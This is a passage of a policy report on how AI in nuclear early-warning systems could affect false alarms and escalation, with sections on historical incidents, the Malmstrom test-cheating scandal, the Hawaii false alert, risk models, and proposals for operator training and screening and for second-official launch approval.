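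AI may also take over the work that lets people notice errors. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI handles more of the technical details so that users can concentrate on higher-level choices. In nuclear warning, however, the evidence of a fault has often been in those details, such as the 20 minutes the moon took to cross between two radar beams at Thule.

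Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to strengthen automation bias in a nuclear crisis, and notes that there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Even a well-informed president with about seven minutes to decide could not examine raw sensor data. The president's approval is therefore only as reliable as the checks that officers made earlier. Keeping a human at the final step while removing those checks would offer little protection against a false alarm.

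Sometimes the most important human decision comes before an operator has anything to review. Early reports from the war in Gaza claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, much depended on whoever set those levels, as it would in a nuclear warning system if officials decided in advance what score counted as "high confidence". Standing orders can also require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case a wrong decision would not be due to the operator's bias.

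### Displays that help people check

Explanations are the best-known remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI and, according to the abstract, led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater acceptance helps only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

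For missile warning, this favours showing officers the satellite picture and the radar tracks separately, next to the software's assessment. A written explanation of the software's confidence would be less useful, because officers could not check it against anything. Officers could also record their own reading of the data before seeing the software's conclusion. People in the aircraft experiments always answered before they saw the advice, and they often kept their first answer, even when it was wrong. This design might reduce automation bias but lead to more missed detections. Horowitz and Kahn did not test showing the advice first, so their results don't measure the size of either effect.

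The Defense Science Board recommended changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control over major actions. The F-18 case suggests that, before anyone gives an order, the display should show what the system will do in response. For example, "launchers ready" would appear with a warning that the system will fire automatically.

The Gettysburg's crew needed a display that made it obvious when identification friend or foe (IFF) data were old or missing. A warning centre could likewise show the age of each sensor's data and mark failed sensors, so that officers would not take missing data to mean that no missiles were coming.

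## How a false warning could lead to escalation

For a false warning to start a war, someone has to believe it and act on it. In many of the sequences that worry analysts, the other side also has to react to that action. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett defines an inadvertent nuclear conflict as one that begins when a state misreads an event, such as an exercise or a malfunction, as a sign of a nuclear attack or a provocation.

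### From a false warning to a launch

A leader could launch within half an hour on a false warning alone. Escalation might also take hours or days, if the country that receives the warning takes precautions that alarm the other side.

| Step on the slower path | What could stop it there | What happened in past alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: officers judge whether the warning is real | Data from a sensor that does not share the fault | In November 1979 satellites and radars showed no attack |
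| Precautionary alert: forces prepare to survive or respond | A quick all-clear, and measures that are easy to reverse | In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down |
| The other side sees the alert | An alert too brief to notice, or a message explaining it | Brezhnev complained about the November 1979 alarm, but only after it had ended |
| Counter-alert: the other side prepares its own forces | Leaders who wait, or who choose measures their opponent cannot see | None in the alarms described so far |
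| Launch decision | A leader who waits for explosions | None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached the president |

The precautionary alert is the hardest step to criticise because it is usually sensible. Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, points out that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a warning means. They may raise readiness, send out more surveillance or consult allies because doing nothing seems riskier. An opponent could mistake the surveillance for a search for targets, and the consultations for preparations to fight as a coalition. Phua recommends that leaders ask whether a response is visible, can be reversed, commits them to anything or narrows their later options. Starting a bomber's engines does fairly well on these tests, while a public threat does badly.

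### Why a crisis makes the same signal more dangerous

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so by Bayes' rule a warning is more believable then. Cold War procedures added to this effect. According to a 1993 book by Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence report of an attack. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already have been positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor could have been enough for such a report.

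NORAD also worried that sabotage or jamming might have caused a sensor's sudden failure, so during a nuclear crisis it would have treated the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. A radar malfunction could therefore have supplied the second sign of attack, even if the radar had detected nothing.

Soviet and Russian rules seem to have loosened in a similar way. With forces on high alert, the warning system could send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although it might use stricter criteria to identify targets and track them for longer. These descriptions are more than twenty years old, and the current rules in both countries are secret.

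People would probably also be more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. Podvig thinks Soviet officers dismissed alarms in peacetime partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. During such a crisis, the same expectation would have made a false alarm more convincing.

### How two warning systems could react to each other

Suppose a computer fault in one country produces a false warning, and the air force sends bomber crews to their aircraft. A rival's satellites detect the activity. The rival's intelligence staff raise their estimate of the chance of war, and its commanders move mobile missiles out of their bases. The first country's satellites then detect those missiles moving. Its officers may take the movements as confirmation of the warning, even though their own alert caused them. Under the NORAD rule that Blair described, the false warning and the missile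 movements together could have justified a high-confidence report.

This sequence is hypothetical, and it was unlikely in 1980 because Strategic Air Command's alert on 3 June lasted 31 minutes, which gave Soviet analysts little time to notice it, interpret it and persuade anyone to respond. Software that continuously monitored satellite images and radio traffic might flag such an alert within minutes. If the rival also had standing orders to raise readiness after such a flag, its counter-alert could begin before the first country had cancelled the false alarm. Requiring human approval would not necessarily stop the two sides from reacting to each other's alerts, because each officer would be approving a reasonable precaution.

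Fast monitoring could also reduce tension, since the rival would soon see the bombers' engines stop. That helps only if readiness can fall as quickly as it rises. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for thirteen minutes after the conference ended.

### Attacks on radars and satellites with two jobs

Some sensors, bases and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American research institute, calls these "entangled" and found that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such targets in a conventional war. The attacker might only want to weaken the enemy's conventional operations, but the state under attack would lose part of its nuclear system and might think a nuclear strike was next.

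Ukraine attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites in May 2024. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that drones damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea, on 22 May. A second attack, at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-controlled territory, left signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that both sites monitored Ukrainian forces. An American official denied that the sites had supported Russia's war.

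In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a commentary on Ukraine's use of American weapons inside Russia, nuclear policy specialist Acton (2024) discussed the attacks on the Armavir and Orsk radars. He wrote that the Armavir radar could probably detect some Ukrainian ballistic missiles, but only over a small part of the war zone that included Crimea, and that the Orsk radar was too far away to matter. He argued that the whole world should want Russia to have a reliable warning system and to trust it. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack might be quicker to act on a false or misread warning.

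Acton thought the physical damage mattered little because Russia had other sensors. He was more concerned about how Russian leaders might interpret the strikes. They could expect further attacks, or believe that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, speculated publicly that the United States had known about the strikes or directed them. Russian doctrine allows for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command and control, and the first Trump administration had made a similar threat. Acton considered a nuclear response unlikely, but he thought Russia might raise its alert level to deter more attacks. Russia would have taken that precaution without a false alarm, but any later false alarm would have been more dangerous because of it.

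Iran did something similar in 2026. On the first day of the war, it damaged a large American-made early-warning radar in Qatar, hitting at least one of its three faces, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The Aviationist (2026) reported that photographs published in April suggested worse damage than satellite images had shown. The radar is related to those that watch for attacks on the United States. TWZ notes that losing radars leaves fewer ways to check whether a track is false. Under NORAD's old crisis rule, the loss would also have counted as evidence of an attack, giving officers more reason to believe a false alarm.

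Commercial satellites could create the same problem. Armed forces use them heavily, and a Russian diplomat told the United Nations in 2022 that commercial satellites used in war could become legitimate targets. If a state sent some nuclear messages through a company's satellites, an attacker would have to cut more routes to block its communications. But an enemy who jammed those satellites to disrupt conventional forces might unknowingly cut a nuclear link too. Announcing which satellites carried nuclear messages might deter such an attack, but a nuclear attacker would then know which ones to destroy.

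### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later, blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and eventually dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile, and its government complained that India had not told it immediately.

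The radar operators were right that a missile was coming, so a more accurate detector would have made no difference. But they could not tell that India had fired it by accident. A prompt call from India would have helped more than any improvement in Pakistan's sensors. Pakistan had good reasons for restraint, since a single missile was an unlikely way to start a war and the two countries were not in a crisis. Those reasons would have been much weaker during a border conflict or if there had been ten missiles.

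### When a third party provokes two others

In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) uses the Cold War term "catalytic nuclear war" for a war between two nuclear powers that a third party sets off. Analysts once feared that a small nuclear state would deliberately start one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson thinks AI could make it easier to attack warning systems or spread false information, and so let less capable groups provoke such a war.

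In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The incident didn't require AI and didn't come close to war, but the false report reached a minister without passing through any warning centre, so nobody had validated it before he responded.

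The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warns of a more direct attack, in which hackers insert a false warning into a national system and make an innocent country look responsible. *Ukraine War, Day 1,712* (Lucas, 2026) reports that on 1 November 2026 hackers sent false warnings of nuclear and chemical attacks through Ukraine's public air raid alert system. A public alert system is much easier to reach than a military warning network, so the hack does not show that anyone could do the same to NORAD.

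A third party may also raise the risk of escalation without intending to. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars can draw in great powers on opposite sides, and note that India and Pakistan now have rival great-power patrons for the first time. They break the danger into four factors, but do not quantify it: how often small wars occur, how often great powers join them, how often the fighting then escalates, and how often attempts to calm it fail. Each war that draws in rival great powers adds to the time during which a false alarm would coincide with a crisis.

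### Whether AI gives leaders more time or less

Agahi expects analysts to struggle with the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data during a crisis, and thinks AI software could process it faster. A missile's flight time is fixed, so if officers finished checking a warning sooner, they and the president would have longer to think about what it meant.

Phua doubts that leaders will use the time AI saves to think. Software can classify a signal in seconds, but judging intentions, consulting allies and imagining how an opponent will see a response take about as long as before. An earlier warning may instead lead to earlier action. Kempkey and colleagues add that Cold War leaders often had hours to manage a confrontation, and that AI could shorten those slower decisions too.

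A formula from Barrett and colleagues makes the disagreement more precise. They assume that the probability of an alarm remaining unresolved when time runs out is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

where w is the decision time and y is the average time officers need to resolve an alarm. Their central value for y is 3.5 minutes. With seven minutes available, about 14 percent of alarms would remain unresolved. If software halved the average to 1.75 minutes, the figure would fall to about 2 percent. But if commanders then decided that they could also act in half the time, it would return to 14 percent.

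On this account, AI helps only if leaders keep the old deadline, but armed forces sometimes use faster tools to act sooner. In the war against Iran, the US military used AI to shorten the time needed for targeting, although a commander choosing targets gains more from acting early than a president does from launching early. The formula also treats every alarm as equally easy to resolve. AI might quickly resolve familiar alarms and leave officers with the unusual ones, which would take as long as before.

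In the model, missiles fired from nearby submarines leave almost no time for a decision, regardless of the software used. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the yearly risk would fall by about two-thirds if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

### Estimates of the yearly probability of war

Barrett and colleagues' model is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how likely a false alarm is to cause a US-Russian nuclear war. It uses a fault tree, an engineering diagram that shows which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In the model, an ordinary false alarm causes a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers then promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm that nobody resolves in time can also lead to a launch. The model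 treats alarms as random events with a constant average rate, and draws each input 10,000 times from a range of possible values.

| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Missile display conferences in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
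| Threat assessment conferences in each country | None or two a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | Any value, with an average of one in three | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Any value, with an average of one in two | No cases |

The estimated chance of war averaged 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. In a second version, leaders never launched on a false alarm in calm times. The average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent.

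The launch probabilities are the weakest inputs. The averages of one in two and one in three come from a standard formula for estimating a probability with almost no data, and contain no information about how presidents behave. Someone who thinks a leader would launch on such an alarm only one time in a hundred would get an estimate roughly 30 to 50 times lower. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 alarm. If he is right and the case is removed, the estimated risk oddly goes up, because the model loses its only example of a leader deciding not to launch.

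Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Russia still waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, most of the Russian launches in the model could not happen.

The model is also a poor guide to the benefits of better detection. Because no American threat assessment conference had ever led to a missile attack conference, Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that one would from the number of past alarms that had not. Thirty such alarms give an average chance of about 3 percent for the next one, and ten give about 8 percent. In the model, cutting alarms from thirty to ten would therefore reduce the expected number of missile attack conferences only from 0.94 to 0.83. But officers would not become more likely to believe an alarm just because the estimate was based on fewer past alarms. An AI system that removed two-thirds of serious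 false alarms could do much more good than this method implies, provided it also removed the convincing ones.

The model also omits the slower path to war, in which a false alarm starts a crisis by causing an alert and a counter-alert, because it treats crises as arising independently of false alarms. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that missing paths could make their estimate too low, while some of their inputs are probably too high. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and general trends than to any single figure.

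Barrett and colleagues compare their result with an estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer who put the chance of nuclear deterrence failing for any reason at about 1 percent a year. The agreement is weak support for their result, because Hellman's estimate covers every cause of war and they took their crisis rate from him. The numbers are best read as showing that nobody can rule out or demonstrate a risk of around 1 percent a year.

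### Sound safeguards or good luck

Decades without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the safeguards work, because they rule out only the highest estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war were statistically compatible with a risk of up to 8 percent a year. Extending their period to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 percent. Fifty years without such a war would be unsurprising whether the yearly risk were 1 percent or 0.01 percent, since the chance of getting through them would be about 60 percent in the first case and 99.5 percent in the second.

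The argument therefore depends on the details of particular alarms. Podvig makes the best case for safeguards in the Soviet Union. He gives most of the credit to the decision to retaliate only after explosions. Planners made that decision after studying the alternatives in the late 1960s. They also had a design requirement that an unauthorised launch be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The requirement shows how seriously they took the problem, but it was a target, not a measured result, and it did not cover a launch that leaders ordered because of a false alarm.

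NTI warns against assuming that the "diligence and good luck" of the Cold War will continue. Kempkey and colleagues likewise think the great powers avoided war in that period because their leaders managed a constant danger, sometimes barely.

One way to separate safeguards from luck is to ask whether an alarm would have ended the same way if its accidental details had been different. Waiting for explosions would have prevented a Soviet launch in 1983 whether the screen showed five missiles or five hundred, so it was a safeguard. The independent sensor data that American officers had in 1980 was also a safeguard. But it was luck that Petrov's false alarm showed only a few missiles, and that NORAD's chip did not fail during the Soviet submarine launches that March.

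In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan describes a false warning during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came into view. NORAD had no time to respond before the predicted impact, and the alarm ended when nothing exploded. If the report had come ten minutes before the predicted impact, it would have put much more pressure on the officers and the president.

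Safeguards explain well why most false alarms in calm periods did not lead to escalation. The case for luck is stronger in crises, where there have been few alarms to learn from and officers have more reason to believe a warning. Podvig does not assume the old protections will last. He writes that US-Russian hostility is now more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the potential for a catastrophic misunderstanding is higher than it has been in decades. He also sees some evidence that the war in Ukraine has made every side more cautious.

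## Proposals to ensure that nuclear operators and leaders are competent

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had sensor data that showed no attack, and they knew how to read it. Other people in the chain of command need different skills. A missile crew, for example, checks whether a launch order is authentic but cannot check whether the warning behind it was true.

| Role | What the person must be able to do when a false warning arrives | Checks in the United States that are public |
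|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Tell a missile from a harmless object or a fault, and report how certain they are | Few details |
| Watch officer | Compare independent sensors, call the right conference and cancel a mistaken alert quickly | Reliability screening, at least for those who handle launch messages |
| Missile crew | Recognise a valid order and refuse an invalid one | Reliability screening, regular tests and simulator sessions |
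| Adviser | Explain in about a minute what the evidence shows and what is missing | No known test of this skill |
| Head of government | Understand the options, including waiting, and choose under pressure | None beyond election |

The public checks are strictest for missile crews, who have the least chance of noticing a false warning.

### How the United States screens people now

The main scheme is the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) requires an official to certify people as reliable before they perform certain nuclear duties. "Critical" positions are for people who could damage a weapon or launch it without authority, such as missile crews and bomber pilots, and for those who use launch codes and messages. People in "controlled" positions, such as guards, have access to weapons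 but need little technical knowledge of them.

Candidates go through a background investigation, a review of their health and personnel records, drug testing and an interview. The certifying official looks for emotional stability, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". People in certain command and control positions also face random polygraph tests. After certification, the official must keep observing each person, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability.

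An official can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year. Some findings lead to automatic removal, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the loss of a security clearance. The official can also remove someone they have lost confidence in. A more senior official must review each removal.

The manual's list of typical positions does not name the operators of warning satellites and radars, though some of them might fall under a broad category for people who could disrupt a part of the command system that has almost no backup. The Department of the Air Force's version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, now applies to the Space Force too, but that does not establish which satellite operators need certification.

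The programme mainly guards against insiders who might misuse a weapon. Its only skill requirement for certification is that a candidate show "potential for technical proficiency". A sober, loyal officer with no debts could therefore pass every check and still be poor at recognising a false missile track.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets separate rules for skill and procedure. It requires the armed services to certify people, procedures and software before nuclear operations begin, and to keep evaluating them afterwards. If a unit fails an inspection, the service must tell a senior Pentagon official within 24 hours. The programme's four standards cover accidents, unauthorised launches, inadvertent launches and unauthorised access, so a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning would not breach any of them.

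An older Department of Defense manual sets out the two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present during almost any operation with a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised step. Current rules also bar two people with only interim certification from working as a pair, and bar anyone who knows how to bypass a weapon's safeguards from joining a two-person team with access to a nuclear weapon.

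Exercises can reveal weaknesses that screening misses. In the summer of 2013 a security team at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took too long to retake a missile silo from simulated attackers, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014). An internal review called this a "critical deficiency", and the Air Force expanded the team's training.

Little is publicly known about how other nuclear-armed states screen their personnel. Pakistani officials have described a reliability programme similar to the American one, but outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The United States requires NATO allies whose forces have access to American nuclear weapons to run an equivalent programme.

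### The 2014 cheating scandal

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the answers by chance on the phones of officers they suspected of drug offences. In the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the bombers and land-based missiles, said four officers were at the centre of the cheating, which may have begun as early as November 2011.

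The inquiry substantiated cases against 79 of the base's approximately 200 missile officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The reliability programme depends on members reporting one another, but the cheating was discovered only through an unrelated drug investigation. After learning of it, Air Force Global Strike Command removed the first 34 suspects from crew duty and withdrew their certification.

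The officers do not seem to have needed the answers to pass. Each took three tests a month of about 30 questions, and the pass mark was 90 percent, so they could get three questions wrong on each test and still pass. But their commanders pressed for perfect scores and sometimes based promotions on the scores alone. Wilson said that a "marked fear of failure" had kept people from identifying and working on their weaknesses. The inquiry also found that commanders had sent "conflicting messages", as the Observer-Reporter quotes it, by demanding high scores while tacitly condoning rule-breaking. The Air Force removed nine of the commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

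Almost the whole missile force had retaken the test soon after the scandal broke in January, about two months before these removals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6 percent of the 472 officers passed, about the usual rate. This supports Wilson's view that most could pass honestly, but it does not show how they would handle a confusing message in the middle of the night.

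Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. Reporters at the briefing were sceptical, with reason. Investigators had followed leads from the Malmstrom phones and asked officers at those bases whether they knew of any cheating, but anyone who had cheated had a strong motive to deny it.

The Air Force began recording scores only as pass or fail. It also planned to evaluate missile crews the way it evaluates aircrews, with written exams, a simulated emergency and an observed shift in the field every 17 months. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), a wider review drew on interviews with 835 airmen and a survey of another 1,800, and produced nearly 400 proposed actions.

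One reporter pointed out that the Air Force had promised similar changes six years earlier. It made those promises after the unauthorised transfer of nuclear warheads between two bases in 2007, which its investigators blamed on "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership". The 2014 reforms directly addressed the pressure for perfect scores, but the earlier failure is a reason to judge them by later inspections, not the announcement.

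### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, during a period of high tension with North Korea, Hawaii's emergency management agency wrongly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. An official of the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the drill recording included both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One employee believed the attack was real and sent the alert. State officials said that the five other workers present recognised that it was a drill.

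VOA (2018) reported that the FCC called the employee's misunderstanding the primary error but also blamed a miscommunication between two supervisors and the lack of any requirement for a second person to confirm an alert. The software prompted the same employee to confirm the alert, but the employee still believed that a missile was coming.

The agency reported that the employee had confused real alerts and drills before, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*, and it fired him. He maintained that the system had failed and that he had done what he was trained to do. The agency should not have left someone with that record in sole control of the alert, but a second check would have protected the public whoever was on duty. It would probably have worked that morning, since the employee's colleagues knew it was a drill.

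US Pacific Command confirmed within two minutes that nobody had launched a missile, but the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones because Hawaii's emergency management agency had no procedure for recalling an alert. MPR News (2018) reported that the agency then began requiring two credentialed officers to validate every alert and test, told supervisors about drills in advance and wrote a template for corrections. It also stopped running ballistic missile drills.

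The alert shows that a drill can create a false alarm, as NORAD's test data did in 1979, and that officials need to practise cancelling alerts as well as sending them. It does not show that NORAD would make the same mistake, because it went to the public and not up the military warning chain.

### AI training for operators, nuclear training for developers

Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that most people who build the leading AI models know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many who run those forces or set nuclear policy know little about the latest AI. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told Schneider in *Nukes and AI* that he could not keep up with a specialist in a conversation about what AI could do in his own field, and that this was largely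 true of his colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists recommends special training in critical thinking for people who work with AI under stress.

A useful course for operators would cover the software they use, including what its training data left out, which sensors feed it and how far to trust its confidence scores. Developers would learn how a warning reaches the president, and how an alert that looks harmless to them might look to another country. Stanislav Petrov had both kinds of knowledge in 1983, because he had helped develop the warning software and took shifts using it.

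A short general course on AI might do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than those with the least. The experiment did not test a training course, but it is a good reason to test whether operators reject more wrong advice after a course without also rejecting more correct advice.

Secrecy is the harder problem for developers, many of whom lack the clearance to learn about real procedures. They could work through declassified cases, such as the NORAD false alarms of June 1980, set in a fictional warning centre. Operators would need retraining whenever an update changed how their software behaved.

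### Drills in which the machine is wrong

Warning crews have to rely on drills because none of them has seen a nuclear attack. Instructors could show them a false track with a high confidence score, a sensor that has stopped updating, or two sensors that agree only because they share software. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. He also wants rigorous red teaming, in which specialists try to make a system fail.

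Crews will learn to expect an attack if nearly every drill ends in one, but they will score well by dismissing every warning if nearly all the warnings are false. Instructors should therefore count both the false warnings that a crew accepts and the real ones it rejects.

Drills are better at finding weaknesses than at proving that a crew is safe. A crew that correctly rejects 60 false warnings in a row could still have a true error rate of almost 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 false warnings without a mistake, or 25 years of monthly drills with one false warning each.

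Practice in nuclear power offers some support for regularly testing operators in simulators. American reactor operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must pass an operating test every year, usually in a simulator that imitates equipment failures. However, nobody can check a simulated nuclear attack against a real one, as engineers can check a reactor simulator against a real plant.

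Commanders should keep the simulator physically separate from the live warning network. NORAD did this after 1979, when it built its separate test centre.

### Practice without AI

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that operators would lose skills as they relied more on machines, and might panic if the AI failed. To prevent this, crews could work through some cases without the AI, using only the satellite pictures and radar tracks.

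Airlines have faced a similar problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The comparison is limited because pilots can fly an airliner without the autopilot, but no crew could sort a modern warning satellite's readings by hand. Crews need to keep the narrower skill of examining one suspicious track and deciding whether the sensors really agree.

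Instructors could give crews practice by saving some of the tracks that the Space Force's false-track filter removes and mixing them with real ones. This would take up staff time. Crews would also sometimes do worse than the software, so the practice belongs in a simulator and not on a live shift.

### Making it safe to report mistakes

The Malmstrom inquiry gives commanders a strong reason to reward people who admit errors. Officers who believed any mistake could end their careers hid their weaknesses, so their leaders knew less about the force. In a warning centre, the same fear could lead an operator to hide a misread track that would have revealed a software fault.

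The best-known model for confidential safety reporting comes from aviation. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA's independence from the FAA helps because people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. A nuclear version would need staff who have high security clearances and are outside the operator's chain of command.

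The reliability programme discourages honest reporting, because a report can lead to suspension. Its manual lets officials treat an inadvertent security violation more leniently than a deliberate one, and the services could extend that principle to mistakes in judging a warning. But Hawaii shows the danger of too much leniency. An operator who repeatedly confuses drills with attacks needs retraining or another job, even if they report every case honestly. Honest reporting should therefore protect operators from punishment, but it should not guarantee that they keep their post.

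Commanders would also have to avoid ranking units by how few errors they report, because such rankings would recreate the pressure for perfect scores that led to the cheating.

### Crisis exercises for leaders

Shanahan argues that national leaders must understand what role AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. Regular exercises would let presidents and their advisers practise asking about it before a real warning.

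In a realistic exercise, the president would hear a one-minute briefing and have about seven minutes to decide. Some warnings would turn out to be false. The briefers would practise stating which sensor had not yet reported and whether software had shaped the assessment. The exercise should also let the president wait, because repeated practice choosing strike options could make a launch seem like the normal response.

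There is no direct evidence that such exercises improve a leader's decisions in a nuclear crisis, and people behave differently when they know that an attack is imaginary. Still, the results might provide slightly better estimates of the probability of a launch than those Barrett and colleagues had to assume. A government would have to guard the results closely, since an adversary would gain from knowing what a president usually chose.

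It is also difficult to make a head of government attend exercises. A staff member can stand in for the president, but then the president gets no practice.

### Medical and cognitive checks

A missile officer who starts taking a medicine that could affect their performance may have to stop nuclear duty until a doctor and an official have reviewed it. But the reliability manual applies to organisations within the Defense Department, so it does not cover the president, who uses an authentication code to give the order to launch.

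In 2023, Nikki Haley, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, called for mental competency tests for politicians over 75. Congressman Jamie Raskin has proposed a standing commission to examine whether a president is able to serve. The commission would act under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lets the vice president, together with either a majority of the cabinet or another body created by Congress, declare the president unable to do the job.

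There is a precedent for regular examinations in aviation, where American airline captains must renew a medical certificate at least once a year. But a doctor who disqualified a president could in effect overturn an election. Opponents could use the test for political attacks, and a president could choose a friendly doctor. A short cognitive screening can detect signs of dementia, but it doesn't measure judgment under pressure or predict whether someone will be exhausted, drunk or sedated during an alarm.

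A more modest measure would be for presidents to hand their powers to the vice president while temporarily impaired, for example when taking strong medication. Presidents have already done this for a few hours when going under anaesthetic. Doctors in the reliability programme can in some cases recommend suspending a person without revealing the private reason, and a president's doctor could likewise report only whether the president was fit for duty. The president would still have to agree to the transfer, which makes the measure easier to adopt but means it would not work if the president refused.

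### Requiring a second official to agree to a launch

Some reformers want to end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Senator Edward Markey and Congressman Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both of Columbia University, proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense should certify that a launch order is authentic and the attorney general should certify that it is legal.

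These proposals would restrain an impulsive president more than a mistaken one. The 2017 version of the Markey–Lieu bill exempted cases in which the president had determined that the enemy had launched first, which is what a president would believe during a convincing false alarm. The president's order would also be authentic, and the attorney general would probably consider retaliation lawful.

To guard against false alarms, the second official would have to agree that the evidence showed an attack. The benefit would depend on how independently the official judged. Suppose, for illustration, that the president and the second official would each approve a launch on a given false alarm one time in three. If they judged independently, both would approve one time in nine. If the official always followed the president, the chance would stay at one in three. If the official deferred half the time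 and judged independently otherwise, it would be two in nine.

Two people who hear the same briefing will not judge independently, so the second official would be a better check if they had a direct line to someone who could see the satellite and radar data separately. The second official should also be someone the president cannot dismiss during the call, such as the vice president.

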